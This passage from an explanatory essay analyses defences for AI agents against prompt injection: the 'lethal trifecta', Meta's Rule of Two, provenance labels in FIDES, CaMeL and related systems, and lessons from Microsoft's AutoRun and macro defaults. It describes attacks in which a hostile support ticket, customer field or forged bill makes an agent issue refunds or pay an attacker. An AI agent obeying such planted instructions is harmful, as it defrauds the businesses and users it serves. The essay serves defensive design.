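All these systems require a company to rebuild its agent. Limiting what an agent can combine is simpler. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, uses "lethal trifecta" for the combination behind attacks like EchoLeak: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Companies can repair their own products when someone finds such a hole, but they can't protect a user who assembles tools from different sources, as MCP encourages people to do. He advises those users to avoid the combination entirely. That takes care, because a single tool may provide all three parts. GitHub's MCP server could read public issues that anyone can write, open private repositories, and publish what it found there in a pull request.

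The trifecta describes the theft of data, so it doesn't quite cover a ticket that steals a refund. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the last property to include changing anything, such as making a payment. An agent may then have at most two of the three properties in a session, unless a person or some other reliable check supervises it. Meta gives these examples:

| Agent | What it may do | How the company limits the rest |
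|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | Read the web and use private data | A person confirms bookings, and the agent can't open web addresses it made up |
| Web researcher | Read the web and send requests anywhere | The browser has no saved logins and little private data |
| Internal coding agent | Use sensitive systems and change them | The agent reads only material from known authors, with people reviewing exceptions |

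The shop's agent has all three properties, so under this rule someone has to approve its refunds. The shop might try to avoid that by removing `lookup_customer`, which would leave the agent without private data, but a hostile ticket could still make it pay out. The rule prevents this only if the shop counts the payment system as sensitive, which Meta's wording allows but doesn't state.

Starting a new session with an empty context resets the count, but this is safe only if nothing untrusted carries over. A saved summary of the ticket could bring the attacker's instruction into the new session. Meta also allows an agent to browse the web and then open internal systems, provided it can no longer communicate externally. Meta says the rule isn't sufficient on its own, partly because a user may confirm a warning without thinking.

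A developer needs only a list of tools to apply either rule. But both rules restrict a session equally whether the text it reads is hostile or harmless, and however much of it there is. The ordinary agent with labels in the FIDES test worked roughly this way and completed only a fifth of the Slack tasks.

### Wrong answers in permitted places

Labels don't stop untrusted text from corrupting an answer that the policy allows. In an example from Costa and colleagues, an email contains instructions for the quarantined model to produce an empty summary, which the agent then sends to the right person. A stricter policy could require the contents of every message to be trusted, but then the agent could never send a summary of ordinary email.

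The researchers' main reply is to limit how much an answer can contain. FIDES can force the quarantined model to answer yes or no, and a policy can accept such an answer even from untrusted text, because one word can hardly carry an instruction. If the shop's program asks whether the kettle arrived broken and pays when the answer is yes, a dishonest customer can still get the money by lying, but he can't change the amount or the account it goes to. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering, because the attacker can choose only among steps already in the plan. For the shop, the result is no worse than a customer lying to a human clerk. It would be much worse if the answer determined whether the shop deleted the customer's account.

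### Documents that are meant to give instructions

Some tasks require the agent to do what a document says. AgentDojo's banking tasks include reading a bill and paying it, which an agent can't do if it isn't allowed to take the account number from the bill. When Garby and colleagues removed endorsement from Randori, its completed runs with Qwen3.7-plus fell from 36 to 30 of 48. But endorsement can also let attacks succeed. The only two successful attacks on Randori were on the same task, in which the attacker had replaced the bill with his own. The CaMeL paper reports a similar case and treats it as outside what CaMeL is meant to prevent.

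No label can distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one in the same folder. A company could check the account on the bill against its list of suppliers, but that would be a return to the fixed policy, which requires knowing the right values beforehand.

Without policy checks, such tasks can undo the planning protection too. When told to follow a file's instructions precisely, CaMeL's privileged model wrote a program with a branch for each tool, which could carry out any instruction in the file. An attacker who could edit the file could then use every tool again.

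### Approvals and the people who set the labels

Labels tend to spread because a combined value is at least as restricted as each of its inputs, so after enough steps most actions may need approval. Kolluri and colleagues reply that a person can approve the data instead of each action. If an email lists ten jobs, the user endorses the email once and the agent does all ten, whereas a conventional agent would ask ten times. With OpenAI's o4-mini, Prudentia needed an average of 19.2 approvals per run of the AgentDojo benchmark, over five runs, counting only the tasks it completed. FIDES needed 36.8 but completed slightly more tasks (75.7% against 73.2%).

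These counts assume that the person always decides correctly. Endorsing an email also means checking all ten jobs at once, and a hostile eleventh job would be endorsed with the rest. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that prompts could show where the data came from, but they leave the design to later work. Hossain and colleagues' study of approval prompts suggests that such information would help, but that people would still approve some unsafe requests.

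Someone also has to decide what to trust. Costa and colleagues labelled a field untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it. This gave them a clear baseline, but the labels covered exactly the attacks in the test, and a company has no such list of the attacks it will face. The researchers also wrote three general policies and added the labels with small pieces of code around the tools. A company would have to do the same for its own tools and data.

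Labelling is easy to get wrong. The shop's developers might label everything from `lookup_customer` as trusted because it comes from the shop's own database, even though customers type their own names and delivery notes into it. A customer could enter an instruction to the model in one of those fields. It is safer to treat every field as untrusted by default until someone has found out who can write to it, although this blocks more refunds in the meantime.

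## What changing an insecure default achieves and costs

The shop can decide in an afternoon to treat every customer field as untrusted, and the shop itself has to sort things out when the rule blocks an honest refund. A company whose software runs on hundreds of millions of computers faces a harder decision, because some of its customers depend on the unsafe behaviour. Microsoft changed two insecure defaults, for AutoRun in 2011 and for Office macros in 2022, and researchers counted attacks before and after each change.

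### AutoRun and Conficker

When someone inserted a disc or plugged in a USB drive, Windows checked it for a file called `autorun.inf`. Microsoft's *AutoRun changes in Windows 7* (2009) explains that this file could add commands to AutoPlay, the menu of options for a new drive, and that many companies used it to start their installers. One click on the added entry ran a program from the drive. If the user had earlier told Windows to always make the same choice, the program ran without a click.

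The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008, and a new version soon began using AutoRun to spread. TahawulTech reports that an infected computer copied a malicious `autorun.inf` to every connected USB drive. When the owner plugged the drive into another computer, the AutoPlay menu showed two entries for opening the folder to view its files. One was Windows' own, and the other ran the worm. Cohen, in *Improvements to AutoPlay*, admitted that even a knowledgeable and careful person could easily pick the wrong one. Windows couldn't distinguish them either, because it had no way to determine whether the manufacturer, a user or malware had supplied the entry.

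In April 2009 Microsoft announced that Windows 7 would ignore these entries except on CDs and DVDs. Users of the older Windows XP and Vista could download the same change from 25 August, according to Microsoft's *Autorun*. In February 2011 Microsoft began delivering it through Windows Update, at first as an option and later automatically. More than 500 million computers installed it that way, according to the *Microsoft Security Intelligence Report* (Faulhaber, Lambert and colleagues, 2011).

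Microsoft measured the effect with a free tool that runs on more than 600 million computers a month and removes common malware. In the table, the fall in infections by all the main malware families that used AutoRun comes from Computerworld's *Windows XP, Vista AutoRun update reduces malware infections by 82%* (2011), and the change for one of them, a worm called Rimecud, comes from Faulhaber and colleagues.

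| Windows version | Effect of the February 2011 update | Fall in AutoRun-family infections, January to May 2011 | Change in Rimecud removals per 1,000 scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| XP SP3 | Changed the default | 62% | −2.7 |
| Vista SP1 | Changed the default | 68% | −1.3 |
| Vista SP2 | Changed the default | 82% | −2.2 |
| Windows 7 | None, as it already had the new default | Not given | −0.1 |

Infection rates fell 59% on Windows XP and 74% on Windows Vista from their 2010 levels, according to Microsoft's *Autorun-Related Malware Declines and the June 2011 Security Bulletin Release* (2011).

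Windows 7 serves as a comparison group, because if Rimecud had been dying out for some other reason, removals should have fallen there too. The comparison is rough, since Windows 7 computers probably started with fewer Rimecud infections, and the published figures don't include the starting rates. But the comparison, together with the timing and size of the falls, makes a good case that the update caused much of the decline.

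The figures can't show how many infections AutoRun caused. Shostack (2011) explained in *Deeper insight into the Security Advisory 967940 update* that Microsoft knew which malware could use AutoRun, but not how the malware had reached each computer. Faulhaber and colleagues attributed 43% of the infections they analysed to AutoRun, but got this figure by dividing each malware family's infections equally among the methods it was known to use.

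Conficker itself hardly declined. Microsoft's antivirus products detected it 1.86 million times in the first quarter of 2011 and 1.79 million times in the second. It could still spread through an old Windows flaw and by guessing passwords. In December 2012, *Old Malware Problem Resurfaces* (Poremba, 2012) reported that AutoRun malware had returned.

The update may also have helped people who didn't install it. Computerworld reports that infection attempts fell even on computers that Microsoft's antivirus software already protected. A Microsoft manager compared this to a reduction in second-hand smoke. A worm's infections keep growing only if each infected computer infects more than one other on average. Closing one route on most computers can bring that average below one, and infections then decline everywhere.

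### Macros from Melissa to the 2022 block

Companies use macros, which are small programs inside documents, to automate work such as filling in forms. In early versions of Word, a macro with the right name ran as soon as someone opened the document. In *That didn't last!*, Ducklin (2022) describes how the first macro viruses, from 1995, copied themselves into Word's global template and from there into every document the user opened.

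Melissa spread much faster in March 1999 because it used email. It arrived as a Word document from someone the recipient knew. If the recipient opened it and let the macro run, the macro sent the document to the first 50 addresses in their Outlook address book. It also lowered Word's security settings so that later macros could run without a warning.

Microsoft made it harder for macros to copy themselves, which helped end self-spreading macro viruses. Office also began asking users before it ran a macro. Criminals responded by writing individual documents that told the reader which button to press to run the macro, often with an arrow and a plausible reason. Administrators could block macros in files from outside the company, but the setting was off by default. Sophos' *Office macro security on again off again feature now back on again* says that small businesses and home users in particular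 found the setting hard to turn on.

In February 2022 Microsoft announced that Office would block macros in files from the internet by default. Windows attaches a Mark of the Web label to such files, so the block relied on provenance, as FIDES does. The new message had a button to learn more about the risk but none to run the macro.

The rollout began that spring. On 6 July a Microsoft employee wrote in a comment that the company had started rolling the change back "based on feedback received", and apologized for starting before announcing it (The Hacker News' *Microsoft Quietly Rolls Back Plan to* (2022)). Two days later Microsoft said the rollback was temporary (Dark Reading's *Microsoft Reverses Course on Blocking Office Macros by Default*). It resumed the rollout later that month. Microsoft never described the feedback in detail. Ducklin inferred that the rollback happened because enough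 companies relied on macros from outside and weren't ready to change how they worked.

### Where the attackers went

Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* found that attackers' use of macro attachments fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Proofpoint's underlying counts, reported by Computer Weekly, include just under 70 campaigns that used the main kind of macro in October and about 21 in June.

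Over the same period, the number of campaigns using container files or Windows shortcuts rose by nearly 175%. A container, such as an ISO or RAR file, holds other files. Windows put the Mark of the Web on the container but not on a document extracted from it, so Office treated the document as local and showed the old one-click warning. CaMeL's interpreter similarly lost labels when it inserted untrusted values into longer text. Attackers could also replace the document with a program or a shortcut that started one.

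Computer Weekly credits the block with the fall in macros, but Proofpoint's count ended in June, before Microsoft had finished the rollout. Many attackers seem to have moved away from macros because of the announcement. The timing fits this explanation, since more than half of the 15 groups that Proofpoint saw using ISO files had started after January 2022. But there was no comparison group like Windows 7, and a single gang could change the totals. For example, attacks using an older kind of Excel macro rose sharply in March, when the criminals behind the Emotet malware increased their activity.

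Proofpoint also counted campaigns, not infections, so its figures are good evidence that attackers changed their methods but don't show that fewer people lost data or money. The AutoRun figures do show fewer infections. Part of the reason may be that a worm already in circulation keeps using the methods its author gave it, while criminals who run email campaigns can quickly switch to a new file type. Attackers who use prompt injection can also change their methods quickly, so a stricter default in an agent harness may also move some attacks elsewhere.

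### Why the changes took so long

Microsoft didn't call the 2011 change a security update because AutoRun was working as designed. Shostack wrote that it was "not a bug, it's a feature". He said Microsoft had wanted to discuss the change before it shut down a feature with real uses, and that its partners had concerns. One commenter on Cohen's post had clients who wanted software to install itself from a USB stick, and several kept portable programs on their drives. Some manufacturers got around the change by making part of a USB drive look like a CD. Twenty-two months passed between the announcement and delivery through Windows Update.

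The benefits and losses also fell on different people. AutoRun saved software companies from having to explain how to start an installer, which made Windows more attractive to them. The owner of an infected computer had to get it cleaned, and so did everyone whose computer was then infected by his USB drive. Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that this is normal when companies compete to become the dominant platform. The winner needs other companies to build on its product, so it makes their work easy at first and adds security later. MCP's first design principle, that servers should be extremely easy to build, fits that description, although its designers may only have wanted to save developers work.

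Warnings let a platform keep the convenience while appearing to deal with the risk. They move the decision to the user, who often has less information than the software. A person looking at the AutoPlay menu couldn't tell the two entries apart. Someone with a macro document had to judge a program she couldn't read, and the only explanation she saw came from the attacker. Thurrott quotes Microsoft as saying that users "unknowingly enable" malicious macros.

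### Opt-ins, warnings and defaults compared

The available measurements cover different products and different outcomes:

| Approach | Example | What researchers or companies measured |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | AutoRun update as a download, 2009 to 2011 | No published count of downloads, and detections of AutoRun worms were still rising in late 2010 |
| Opt-in | GitHub's read-only mode for agents | About 17% of users turned it on |
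| Warning | Claude Code's permission prompts | Paid testers refused 13.6% of planted dangerous commands |
| Changed default | Automatic AutoRun update | More than 500 million installations, and infections down 62 to 82% |
| Changed default | Blocking macros from the internet | Macro attachments down about 66% before the rollout was complete, with infections not measured |

Someone who wants an agent to edit code has a good reason to leave read-only mode off, so the 17% that Model Context Protocol reports doesn't measure only how many people bother with security. The AutoRun comparison is cleaner because Microsoft offered the same change to the same versions of Windows twice, first as a download that people had to find and then as an automatic update. Infections fell sharply after the automatic update.

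People heed some warnings more than others. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt studied more than 25 million browser warnings. Chrome users clicked through about a quarter of malware and phishing warnings, but 70% of security certificate warnings. One likely reason is that a malware warning means the browser has evidence against the site, while a certificate warning is often a false alarm. Office's macro warning and most agent permission prompts resemble certificate warnings because they appear for harmless actions as well as dangerous ones.

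### MCP's deprecation window

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) now has a formal process for retiring unsafe features, described in its *Feature lifecycle*. The maintainers first release a revision that marks the feature as deprecated, which means it still works but new software shouldn't use it. They must then wait at least twelve months before releasing a revision without it. They can shorten the wait to ninety days if the feature has a published vulnerability or attackers are known to be exploiting it, and the problem can't be fixed while keeping the feature.

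Client self-registration, one of the conditions for the attack on proxy servers, was deprecated on 28 July 2026, so it will remain in the protocol until at least the end of July 2027. The shorter period probably doesn't apply, because a proxy can prevent the attack by asking for consent to each client.

Twelve months is short compared with the history of AutoRun or macros, but removing a feature from MCP also has less effect. Microsoft could send its change to hundreds of millions of computers, whereas MCP's maintainers publish a document and can't update a server that another company runs. The policy also doesn't require the development kits to drop a removed feature.

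The process is also untested because, according to Model Context Protocol, the maintainers have not yet removed anything under it. The registry of deprecated features includes HTTP+SSE, an old method of connecting to remote servers, which MCP replaced in March 2025. Under the registry, HTTP+SSE can be removed three months after the policy's final approval, but the July release announcement promised developers about a year.

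Software can therefore be less strict than the specification. Few of the authorization servers that Obsidian Security tested supported the client documents that MCP gives priority over self-registration. MCP's cautious defaults for tools without annotations also depend on clients to apply them, and the maintainers say that clients differ in how strictly they do so. They also say that many servers ship without annotations. A client that applied the defaults fully would constantly ask for confirmation. The maintainers made annotations optional to keep servers easy to write.

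A redesign can also introduce new default trust. The July revision removed protocol sessions, and with them the risk of stolen session identifiers. But a server that pauses a task to ask the user something may now give the client a record of the task, which the client returns with its next request. Akamai (2026) warns that if the server doesn't check this record, an attacker could alter it and take over another user's task. The specification tells developers to verify the record but lets them choose how. A developer who doesn't read the warning could repeat the mistake of PHP's `register_globals`, which let visitors set program state in much the same way.

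### Strict defaults now or later

The main argument for making a default strict now is that the change becomes more disruptive as more users come to depend on the loose behaviour. Blocking macros in 1996 would have annoyed a few enthusiasts, but by 2022 whole companies had built their work around them. MCP's Python and TypeScript SDKs have each passed a billion downloads, so the easiest time to tighten the protocol's defaults may already have passed.

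Model Context Protocol users accept disruption when they get something in return. The July revision broke software that relied on sessions, but the project says many developers had asked for a design without sessions because it makes servers easier to run at scale. A default that only blocks things will have fewer supporters, so maintainers might do well to include it in a release that developers already want.

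However, a developer who finds one harness too strict can install another within minutes, whereas Windows users could never switch that quickly. If users leave the strict harness for one with no checks, the stricter default has made them less safe. The maintainers of MCP report that developers who build autonomous agents already see confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxing instead. Relying on sandboxing is reasonable for a coding agent whose mistakes stay inside the sandbox. It helps the shop much less, because a sandboxed agent that pays refunds must still be able to reach the payment service.

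Nobody seems to have measured how many people abandon a strict agent tool for a looser one. In most known cases, people kept the product and disabled the protection. Within days, Git's developers added a way to turn off the ownership check, and many Claude Code users wrote rules that let any Python program run. One commenter on Cohen's post had turned off Windows Vista's permission prompts after getting three while creating a folder and moving something into it.

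The risk seems greatest when a protection interrupts ordinary work. The AutoRun update mostly avoided this because people could still open a drive and start a program by hand, CDs worked as before, and Microsoft supplied a tool for reversing the change. Companies can also change the default for new installations first, as AWS did with its metadata service and Microsoft did with Windows 7. This leaves older systems exposed but doesn't break existing setups. Since so many agents are new, this approach would cover a good share of them within a year or two.

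The shop could keep its own strict default just as narrow by having `issue_refund` reject any order that doesn't belong to the current ticket and leaving `read_ticket` unchanged. Staff would rarely notice, because nearly every legitimate refund would pass. If they started avoiding the agent and paying refunds through the old web page, the shop could see this in its payment records and find out which legitimate refunds the rule was blocking.
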